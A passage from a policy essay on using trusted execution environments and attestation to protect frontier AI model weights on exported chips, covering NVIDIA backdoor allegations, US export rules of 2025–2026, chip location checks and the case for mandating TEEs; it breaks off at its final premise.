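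NVIDIA denied the allegation at once and repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company compared backdoors and kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government access through stored copies of its keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. NVIDIA argues that any built-in access creates a single point of failure that attackers will exploit.

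This is a good argument against backdoors, though NVIDIA's own certificate authority is also a single point of failure. Outsiders also can't confirm the denial. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's closed designs and lack of public specifications make the H100 hard to check thoroughly, and the H20 has the same architecture. The public record therefore neither proves nor rules out the Chinese allegation.

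In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a monitoring service for data centres, which it described as optional. It repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But on 30 November 2026 it made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some cloud companies outside the US. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for US Commerce Department audits.

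Fleet Intelligence is not a hidden backdoor. Its program on the customer's machine is open source and cannot change the machine's settings, according to Converge Digest. But NVIDIA's 2025 statement had defended software features as optional and under the user's control, which no longer holds for these customers. The tool also checks GPUs through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which labs can use before releasing weights. An importing country therefore has some reason to see attestation as a means of US oversight as well as a security feature. (Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which excludes the H20.)

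The dispute did not end US chip sales to China. In 2026 Washington eased its controls on the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the sales. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers were approved to purchase about 880,000 less advanced US chips, including H200s. Beijing has reportedly been reluctant to allow the purchases, but The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) links this to the progress of China's own chip industry, so the reluctance is only weak evidence that Chinese officials believe the H20 has a backdoor.

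### Does a TEE only move the trust?

Gloria Z argues that a TEE whose hardware nobody can audit only shifts trust to the chip makers. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) similarly describes a single TEE as concentrating trust in one piece of hardware and its manufacturer.

Defenders of TEEs can reply that TEEs reduce what has to be trusted. *Kettle* (2026), a system that uses TEEs to show which source code produced a program, replaces trust in a whole build service with trust in the TEE hardware and some standard cryptography. One chip maker is also easier to examine than dozens of data-centre companies. Researchers in any country can buy its chips and test them, and a proven backdoor would cost it sales everywhere.

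The reply is stronger for weights than for most secrets, because every site that runs a model holds the same weights. Suppose a lab uses 30 operators, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of stealing them. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45 percent

If a TEE really removed the need to trust the operators, the lab could accept a fair amount of risk from the chip maker and still be better off.

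With current server processors, the lab has to trust the chip maker completely and still trust the operator not to attack the hardware. *Kettle* acknowledges that an operator with physical access can break the protection. The goal of relying on one well-examined maker is also mostly unmet, because so much of the hardware is closed to outside inspection.

### Ways to check the maker

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip on which every later check depends. Outsiders can search them for flaws and backdoors. Gloria Z writes that some open designs have reached commercial products, such as Chromebooks. It is unconfirmed whether any AI server on sale uses an open design for its attestation keys. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own closed security processors.

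An open root of trust would leave much of the TEE unexamined, including the memory encryption and the GPU's firewall. Buyers also can't easily tell whether the factory followed the published design. And an open design doesn't change who controls the certificate authority, so a maker could still certify a key that belongs to no chip.

Independent audits already exist for hardware in AI servers. Gu and colleagues cite Google's 2022 review of AMD's security processor and its 2023 review of Intel's TDX, and they also examine the H100 from outside. Jang recommends that governments judge confidential computing by such audits, bug bounties and attacks by hired testers, as well as by whether a chip has the feature.

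An audit of the design cannot show whether the maker has kept copies of chip secrets or who can use its signing keys. To find out, auditors would have to inspect the factory and the certificate authority. Gloria Z notes that everyone else must then trust the auditors. An importing country might accept the result if its own experts took part, though a maker may hesitate to show them its most sensitive systems.

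A physically unclonable function lets a chip derive a key from tiny physical differences between chips of the same design, such as whether each of many memory cells starts up as 0 or 1. Nobody has to generate the key elsewhere and burn it into the chip, so the maker never needs to have a copy. The H100 doesn't appear to use this method, since its identity key is in fuses.

The method still requires certificates, because a remote lab has to learn that a public key belongs to a real chip, and the maker could lie about that. The lab could avoid the problem by reading the public key from the chip before shipping it and accepting only that key afterwards. This would protect against both a false certificate and a retained copy, if the chip follows its stated design.

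*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) takes a related approach that works on a consumer Blackwell card. It identifies a GPU by small differences in memory access times, with no vendor key or special hardware. This may help confirm which chip is responding, but it doesn't keep the operator from reading the weights.

Composite attestation already combines attestations from more than one maker, for example Intel and NVIDIA on the server that Asad and Grunseid tested. However, even if both makers sign, a backdoor in either the processor or the GPU would expose the weights.

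A lab can check whether a calculation was correct by running it on chips from two makers and comparing the answers. But each additional machine that holds the whole model gives an attacker another place to steal it. Combining Intel, AMD and NVIDIA also doesn't help a country that distrusts the US government, since all three are American. Arm, which is based in Britain, has its own TEE architecture, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator in September 2026 because no production hardware was available.

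### Standards for accelerators

Auditors have no agreed standard for what a GPU's TEE must do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers hardware security in its IR 8320 series. It finished the main report in May 2022 and released a draft on confidential computing, IR 8320D, in February 2023. The series deals with processors and offers example systems as templates. China's general framework for confidential computing, GB/T 45230-2025, took effect in August 2025.

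According to Jang, neither NIST nor China covered accelerators in December 2025, and no international standard did. Whether NIST or China has since added them is unconfirmed. Jang recommends that the US Commerce Department support new guidance, possibly as an update to NIST IR 8320. To help with the problems described here, that guidance would have to cover how makers create, store and certify chip keys, and how a GPU isolates its memory.

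## Export rules, and what TEEs can enforce on exported chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which advanced chips and servers need an export licence. In 2025 it also came close to regulating how foreign data centres protect model weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and buyers. It also put model weights under export control for the first time.

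The US export classification number for model weights, 4E091, covered models that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train and whose developers had kept the weights private. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS would normally approve licences for 18 allied countries and refuse them for everywhere else. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were exempt.

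A company from the United States or an allied country could still send controlled weights without a licence to recipients outside China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre storing the weights had to meet security standards set out in a supplement to the rule.

BIS did not name TEEs or confidential computing anywhere in that supplement. These were the terms that mattered most for weights:

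- The data centre had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- It needed "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering".
- It had to store weights on devices that no other organisation used.
- It had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights.
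- It had to vet everyone who could enter without an escort.

A TEE might have counted towards the tampering requirement, but a data centre could have complied without one. The supplement also required compliance with the advice in the US National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). The agency recommends hardware protection for stored weights where feasible, for instance in a hardware security module. This does not protect weights while they are in use.

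The limit on outgoing data resembled RAND's proposal from the year before but was much looser. If an interface could let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to replace it with a narrow, carefully reviewed one, such as a service that only answers prompts. For a 1-terabyte model, six months corresponds to about 63 kilobytes per second, 40 times the rate RAND's cap would allow.

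BIS dealt with the risk of a dishonest operator mainly by restricting who the operator could be. Data-centre companies with a special BIS authorisation could keep controlled weights outside the allied countries only in facilities that a US or allied company owned or ran. This restriction would have excluded many operators that a model owner has reason to distrust, but it would have given less protection against the host state, which can enter a US company's building as easily as a local company's.

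None of these terms applied. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, and the security standards in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The rule of November 2026

The formal end came 18 months later, when BIS released an interim final rule in mid-November 2026. This type of rule takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

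The new rule removes 4E091, so the amount of computing used to train a model no longer determines whether its weights need an export licence. It also removes the country tiers and the special data-centre authorisation, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS still claims authority over advanced chips worldwide, including those that a foreign company has built into its own servers.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting the same chips in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its hardware will go to a data centre that gives certain companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*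 (2026) lists 24 such countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

TPP is, roughly, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 758 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The threshold is lower than the Diffusion Rule's, which let one buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a licence.

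The data centre can be anywhere in the world. (One news report, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the control as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, but the law firms agree that what counts is the customer's headquarters.) Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

- Computing power counts together across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as if they were one.
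- A customer from an unlisted country counts too if it trains or supplies models for a company from a listed one.
- If a data centre starts renting chips to such customers after importing them, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

Exporters have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the exporter is presumed to know about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that already exceeded the threshold on 19 November 2026 has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue.

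Computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, is exempt. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify.

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. US-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments monthly. Under a separate arrangement, BIS presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

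It is unclear whether all of this will survive a legal challenge. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. If a court agreed that BIS needed a new law, the control on rented computing would be more vulnerable than the licence requirement for the five countries, which covers ordinary shipments.

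### The June 2026 letter on two Anthropic models

Commerce can still control individual models without a classification number for weights. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company for a specific item.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export controls directive about its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

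Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on an existing rule about foreign military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and were not required to (S&P Global (2026)). Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

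The June letter covered access to the models as well as copies of their weights, so a licence was needed even for foreign customers to send prompts over the internet. The Diffusion Rule had allowed this without one. A TEE could not have helped Anthropic comply with the letter, because it keeps the weights secret but still delivers the model's answers to whoever is using it.

The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) said the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers, with implications for the wider US AI industry. A lab that plans to run a model abroad therefore has to consider that Commerce could stop the service within a day, however well the lab protects the weights.

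### Does any US rule require a TEE?

No US export rule in force at the end of 2026 appears to require a TEE. The law firms' accounts of the November rule cover ownership checks, records and reports, but not encrypting weights or attesting hardware. Some exporters may already have to use TEEs, because BIS can attach security conditions to individual licences, which it does not normally publish.

The American AI Exports Program could include such a requirement. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of US chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Each package must include security measures for its AI models and systems, but the order lets the companies choose which ones. Jang's submission to Commerce is one of several proposals to fill this gap with TEEs. Commerce may have since set more specific terms, but this is unconfirmed.

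Two bills in Congress concern exported chips more directly:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, within 180 days of becoming law | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025; later progress unconfirmed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips | Not law as of 18 November 2026 |

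Although neither bill was written to keep weights secret, the Chip Security Act could encourage the use of attestation, because a remote examiner needs to know which chip is responding.

### Two aims that need different things from the operator

Supporters of TEEs on exported chips often have two aims. One is to keep weights from the operator. NVIDIA's reference design for models on customers' own premises serves this aim. The other is to control the chip, so that it stays where the exporter sent it and does only what its licence allows.

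Both aims rely on the same parts, including a secret key in the chip, signed firmware and signed reports. They differ in what happens when the operator doesn't cooperate:

| | Keeping weights secret | Controlling the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | The model owner | The exporting government |
| What the operator might do | Copy the weights | Move the chip, or rent it to a forbidden customer |
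| If the operator refuses attestation | It gets no key and can't run the model | The chip keeps working |
| What has to be attested | Each TEE that receives the key | Every chip, for as long as it is in use |

A model owner can enforce attestation by withholding the weights the operator needs. Once a government has allowed a chip to be exported, however, the operator has everything it needs to use the chip. The government can still threaten to stop future sales, as BIS does in the November rule, or the chip maker can build a chip that stops working without permission.

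### Checking where a chip is

The simplest location check is to look up the chip's internet address, but an operator can disguise this by routing the traffic through another country. A more reliable method measures how long the chip takes to answer:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its identity key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and notes the time that has passed.

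Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 6 milliseconds after the server sends its query, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make a distant chip seem near.

In practice, the result is less precise because the chip needs time to sign and cables rarely run in a straight line. If the server cannot distinguish 5 milliseconds of signing from 5 milliseconds of travel, the possible distance to the chip grows by 500 kilometres. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check that imprecise from a server there could not show which side of the border a chip was on. The check needs many trusted servers, preferably close to the data centres, and signing times that vary little.

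Without the signature that attestation provides, the operator could put any computer near the trusted server and have it answer in the chip's place. An attacker who has extracted the chip's identity key can still do this, wherever the chip is. The published interposer attacks targeted keys in server processors, so a check that uses the GPU's own key would avoid that known weakness.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in building such a system, with its Fleet Intelligence service. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA's location feature used the GPUs' confidential computing functions and estimated a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The service does not cover the H100s and H200s that many data centres abroad still use.

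Location checks are mainly useful against smuggling. If a server sold to a company in Malaysia turns up in China, or stops responding, the exporter has a reason to investigate. Location checks do much less to enforce the control on remote access. When a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia, the chips never move, so they pass every check.

### Licences enforced on the chip

An on-chip licence would give a government some of the power that a model owner has through the decryption key. The chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence from the chip maker or a public authority. A renewal could work like this:

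1. The chip generates a nonce and stores it in memory that survives a restart.
2. The operator sends the nonce to the licensing authority with a report on where the chip is and who uses it.
3. If the authority is satisfied, it signs a licence that contains the nonce, the chip's identity and an allowance, such as 90 days of running time.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its hardware and deletes the nonce, so the operator cannot use the same licence twice.
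5. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. At zero, it slows down or stops.

The chip has to count its own running time because the operator could give it a false date. The operator must also be unable to replace the firmware that does the counting. Chips already abroad are poor candidates for this restriction because their operators would have to install it themselves and could keep the old firmware.

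No company is publicly known to sell an AI accelerator that stops working without a government's permission, but parts of the technology already exist. Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers can unlock after purchase with a signed licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explores designs that would let an AI chip enforce a wider range of rules.

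Importing countries would have good reason to object, because an expired licence would stop all use of the chip. The licensing authority's signing key would also be a valuable target, because a thief could use it to license every smuggled chip. If the authority lost its only copy of the key, every chip would eventually stop working.

An on-chip licence also does not protect weights, because a licensed GPU can still run in ordinary mode. Even a GPU that protects weights perfectly can do work for a forbidden customer.

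### What a TEE hides from a data centre that must know its customers

The November rule expects data centres to find out more about their customers, while a TEE is meant to stop them from seeing what those customers do. How serious the conflict is depends on what the data centre has to find out:

| What the data centre has to establish | Can it do so if the customer uses a TEE? |
|---|---|
| Who owns and controls the customer | Yes, from contracts and company records |
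| How much computing power the customer gets | Yes, because it assigns the GPUs |
| Whether the customer trains models for a company from a listed country | Mostly from what the customer tells it |
| Whether a system only recommends products | Only if attestation covers the program and the model |

The rule's main test, of ownership and quantity, therefore still works. But a TEE makes it harder to detect a customer from an unlisted country that is secretly working for a Chinese company. On an ordinary server, the operator could in principle look into the customer's virtual machine and find training software or another company's data. With a TEE, the operator sees only the number of GPUs, their power use, and the timing and volume of encrypted traffic. These may indicate that the customer is training a model but are unlikely to reveal for whom.

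The loss may be modest, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy and don't routinely search their machines anyway. It would matter more in an investigation, when a company might otherwise agree to search them or a court might order it to.

A customer can also use a TEE to disclose selected facts. For example, an online shop from a listed country might want to use the exemption for recommender systems. The data centre, or an auditor, could examine the ranking program and its model, record their measurement, and accept only a TEE that attests to that measurement. The data centre would then have better evidence than the customer's word, without seeing any shopping data.

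For training, a small monitoring program inside the TEE could report how many operations the customer has performed, or whether the software is training a model. Gloria Z's paper on TEEs concerns this kind of monitoring. The customer and the data centre would have to agree on a program that both trust, and the hardware would have to include it in the measurement. The monitor would still not reveal who receives the finished model, because measuring software cannot establish that a Singaporean customer is acting for a company in Shanghai.

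The two aims can also conflict. A rule requiring every server to offer a TEE so that US labs could protect their weights would give every other customer the same protection. A company that had evaded the ownership check could then use the TEE to hide its work.

### One attested machine among thousands

An attestation covers only the TEE it describes, not the rest of the server. On a server with eight GPUs, one virtual machine could use a single GPU to run an approved recommender system and attest to it correctly, while a second virtual machine uses the other seven to train a language model. The recommender's attestation would be the same if those seven GPUs were idle.

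An attestation can also become out of date. An operator could start the approved program, obtain an attestation, then shut the program down and give its GPU to someone else. This is less of a problem for a model owner, because the next user finds no readable weights.

To show that a data centre is *not* doing something, an inspector would have to account for all of its chips all of the time. Even a small gap can contain a lot of computing. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. If the operator hides 1 percent of them, the hidden GPUs perform:

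100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

In roughly 100 days at full speed, the hidden GPUs could therefore do 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. At 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic for training, this would take about 290 days.

A hidden 1 percent of the GPUs is a much greater concern if the operator has stolen a finished model than if it wants to train one. Training a model at the old 4E091 threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 times as long as with all the GPUs, or about 32 years even at full speed. But the weights of a 1-terabyte model fit on 13 H100s, so 100 H100s could run seven copies at once.

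Under the November rule, the data centre could rent the same 100 GPUs openly to a Chinese company without a licence, because they amount to about 1.6 million TPP, or 13 percent of the threshold. A customer just below the threshold would have about 757 H100s and could do 10²⁴ operations in 15 days. BIS has accepted some remote use to keep the rule workable. A monitoring system for this rule would only have to detect hidden use several times larger than 1 percent.

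For stricter rules, random checks could reduce the work. Suppose an inspector has a complete list of the 10,000 GPUs and picks 300 at random, and the operator has to prove at once what each has been running. The chance of picking at least one of the 100 hidden GPUs is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

This works only if the operator cannot stop the hidden job and start an approved one before the GPU responds. To rule that out, each GPU would need a tamper-proof record of its recent work, which current attestation reports do not contain. The list of GPUs must also be complete. The exporter can compile it from its own sales records, but a GPU smuggled into the building would not be on it and so would never be picked.

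## The case for requiring TEEs in AI servers

A government could require TEEs in AI servers in at least four ways:

- A *feature rule* would let exporters ship only servers that are able to run in confidential mode.
- An *activation rule* would oblige operators to keep that mode switched on.
- A *weights rule* would let model owners send weights abroad only to machines that pass attestation.
- A *testing rule* would add that independent testers must first have attacked the system, with physical tools as well as software, and failed to get the weights out.

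Nearly everyone who recommends the technology asks for less than any of these. In the most specific proposal for exports, submitted in December 2025, Jang asks the Commerce Department to consider accelerator-level confidential computing as one factor when evaluating packages of US chips, models and software. She considers it relevant mainly to the highest-risk deployments, and a package without it could still win approval. IFP, a US think tank, suggests that the government present confidential computing to foreign customers as an option, to ease their worries about sovereignty.

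The AI labs call for TEEs but do not ask for a law requiring them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) lists trusted computing for accelerators first among six security measures. It calls for GPUs that can prove their identity, weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and keys that tie a model to the GPUs of authorised parties. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) includes TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level, which is roughly RAND's SL5. Anthropic co-wrote the design paper with Pattern Labs and has said it is exploring a small, secure program for loading and running its models, because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing.

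The nearest thing to a legal duty is the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers of the most capable models can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise adequate cybersecurity until they publish or delete the weights, according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). They also have to keep a register of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code's appendix on unreleased weights also appears to list attested TEEs, but only where appropriate.

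The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule is the closest US precedent. Under it, BIS would have judged licence applications partly by the security requirements the recipient agreed to (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies*, 2025). A rule on model weights could work the same way, with attestation as one of the requirements.

Some members of Congress want compulsory hardware features for controlling chips. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US congressman Bill Foster (2025) proposes expiring licences and circuits that prove a chip's location. These would hinder smuggling but would not keep weights secret.

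There appears to be no public proposal for a US law requiring TEEs to protect weights, and therefore no industry campaign against one. Objections to related mandates suggest what companies would argue. NVIDIA has said that built-in access gives attackers a single point of failure. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft chip-security bill meant to address such concerns. The bill excludes consumer hardware, forbids features that weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process, and makes the commerce secretary responsible for ensuring that the required mechanisms add no exploitable flaws.

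### The argument in eight premises

None of these advocates sets out the whole case for a mandate. It needs something like the following steps:

1. Owners of frontier models will run them abroad, on machines that others operate.
2. Theft of the weights would harm more people than the owner.
3. Other security measures leave the weights exposed while a machine is using them.
4. TEEs on accelerators close that gap against the attackers that matter.
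5. Model owners and operators will not use TEEs enough without a rule.
6. The cost is acceptable.
7. Someone can check whether they comply.
8. No cheaper measure does as well.

#### 1. Frontier weights will run abroad

US policy encourages this. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of the full technology stack, including models, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 16 March 2026, according to Fudan University. Customer demand encourages it too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions businesses whose data has to stay in a particular place and services that run on internet providers' equipment to reduce delay.

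However, a lab can serve many foreign customers from home. A signal from Singapore to California and back travels about 27,000 kilometres, which takes roughly 135 milliseconds in optical fibre. A model needs several seconds to write a long answer, so delay is a weak reason to send weights abroad, except for uses such as live speech. Laws on where data may be processed are a better reason, because a faster connection does not help a lab comply with them.

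Even those customers might accept an older model. In its security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of international partnerships, OpenAI says that some advanced models may pose risks that are incompatible with certain places, and that it will assess each new model before deploying it. The premise is therefore safe for commercial models in general, but less certain for the few most capable ones, which are the main reason for a mandate.

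#### 2. Theft harms more than the owner

A thief can remove a stolen model's safety measures and train it further for harmful purposes. The owner loses sales, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may have no connection to the owner, so the owner has too little reason to spend money on security.

Suppose a theft would cost the owner $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and TEEs would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point a year. On average, the owner would save $10 million a year and society as a whole would save $50 million. If the TEEs cost $30 million a year, the owner would not buy them, even though they would save society more than they cost. The figures are invented, but any large harm to outsiders has the same effect.

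The harm from stealing a model also fades, because a criminal gains very little from it once a model of similar ability is free to download. The EU code exempts models that are less capable than at least one downloadable model, and the AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, adds that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed to develop a model with a given set of dangerous capabilities. Protecting weights therefore only delays the harm, perhaps by a year or two. That delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it to fix the software that the model could attack. Because the benefit is temporary, though, a mandate should cover only models that are clearly ahead of the best open-weight one.

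#### 3. Other measures leave a gap while the weights are in use

The premise that weights are exposed while in use is sound, since a machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. It is unclear whether thieves would choose to steal them at that point. Jang writes that attackers shifted to data in use as encryption improved elsewhere, but she cites no case of AI weights being stolen this way. A thief may find it easier to bribe one of the lab's employees or copy a forgotten backup, and a TEE in another country would not prevent either.

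The gap matters most at sites where the model owner distrusts the operator, who would also control the guards and the network.

#### 4. TEEs close the gap against the attackers that matter

The case for a mandate is weakest against attackers with physical access to the server. In a December 2025 comment, Jang recommends that Commerce recognise accelerator-level confidential computing as protection against local operators and state actors abroad, and writes that this protection doesn't depend on the host country's legal regime. TEE.fail had already shown that someone with access to a server's memory modules could steal Intel's attestation key, but she doesn't discuss that attack in the comment. She also cites RAND's support for confidential computing but leaves out its condition that the TEE resist physical attack. Her longer explainer includes the condition, along with RAND's remark that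 GPUs did not yet meet it.

The omission matters because the condition determines whether TEEs work against the operator with physical access and the host state, two of the four attackers. Gloria Z, who is broadly sympathetic to TEEs, calls key extraction through the memory wires "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state adversary.

A defender of the requirement could reply that every security measure fails against some attackers, and that with a TEE, an operator still has to commit a deliberate crime with special equipment to steal the weights. On an ordinary server, a single administrator can copy them from a desk. OpenAI takes this view and wants trusted computing to be one of several layers of security because it assumes that individual controls will fail.

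TEEs are worth using because they protect model weights from attackers who can't physically access the machine. They aren't sufficient on their own, particularly at sites where the operator also runs all the other layers.

#### 5. Owners and operators will not use TEEs enough without a rule

The evidence for requiring TEEs is mixed. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, perfectforward reports that Apple, Google and Meta already have TEE-based services in production. No law required them to do this. OpenAI has advertised for a hardware architect whose duties include aligning partners' products with its trusted-computing requirements. According to Jang, NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because a single customer asked for them. Gloria Z thinks it is unrealistic to expect governments to force such changes on companies quickly, and would rather build on what is already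 profitable.

But the services at Apple, Google and Meta mainly protect users' prompts, which is what their customers pay for. Demand for protecting weights on accelerators has been less reliable. In May 2024 Google DeepMind named TPUs with confidential computing as a measure for its most dangerous models. Seventeen months later, at a workshop that Jang attended, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not support it and said more demand might put it on the company's plans. (Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that Google's private AI design mentions TPU enclaves, so this may have changed, or Google may use the word for protection around the chip.)

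Labs are also using more kinds of chips. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom. A lab short of computing power will be tempted to use whatever chips are available, and its weights are then only as secure as the least protected chip that holds them.

There appear to be no public figures on how many TEE-capable servers have the feature switched on, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. NVIDIA's history suggests that one or two large buyers could get a chip maker to act without a law if they insisted.

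#### 6. The cost is acceptable

Confidential mode reduces a Blackwell server's output by a few percent with modified software, but can reduce it by a third with standard software. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a 3 percent loss is equivalent to switching off 300 of them, and a 35 percent loss to switching off 3,500. A lab with skilled engineers might accept a rule requiring confidential mode to be turned on, but a university or small company would lose much more of its output for the same protection, often on work that involves no secret weights.

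A mandate would at least affect few products. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

The larger drawback may be that a requirement would limit the choice of chips. Jang concludes from public documents that only NVIDIA's accelerators have confidential computing on the chip. AMD's Instinct GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link, but have no secure enclave of their own. Strictly requiring the feature would therefore give NVIDIA most of the export market until its rivals caught up, which could take years. NVIDIA started its research around 2019 and shipped the H100's confidential mode in July 2023, so a company that began in 2027 and worked at the same pace would finish in about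 2031.

A rule would also be difficult to keep up to date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that TEEs build some of their cryptography into the hardware. If researchers break one of those methods, owners have to replace the chip. A law that required today's features could commit data centres to equipment that later proves unsafe, so it would be better to specify which attacks the system must withstand.

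#### 7. Someone can check compliance

A feature rule seems easy to check once someone has defined the feature, because customs officers could compare the product number with a list. The definition is harder. Jang's explainer says TPUs and Trainium chips lack on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's, but it also says the H100 protects its memory with access control instead of encryption. Requiring encrypted memory would therefore exclude the H100, while accepting any form of isolation might admit chips that can't attest to their own state.

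A rule requiring operators to turn TEEs on is harder to enforce, because an operator can show the inspector one attested machine and run the others in ordinary mode. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that TEE attestation on accelerators still needs research before governments can rely on it. One of its reasons, that confidential GPUs do not support jobs on several GPUs, is out of date because NVIDIA's eight-GPU Blackwell servers support them. Its conclusion still applies to training runs across many servers.

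A rule on model weights is the easiest to enforce because only a handful of frontier labs exist, and each would have a key service with a log. An auditor could check whether a lab had released keys only to approved chips with current firmware, without visiting foreign data centres. However, the audit would not reveal a forged attestation quote.

A rule requiring testing would need a standard for GPU TEEs, which auditors still lack. The bug bounties, outside audits and hired attackers that Jang recommends would be a reasonable start.

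#### 8. No cheaper measure does as well

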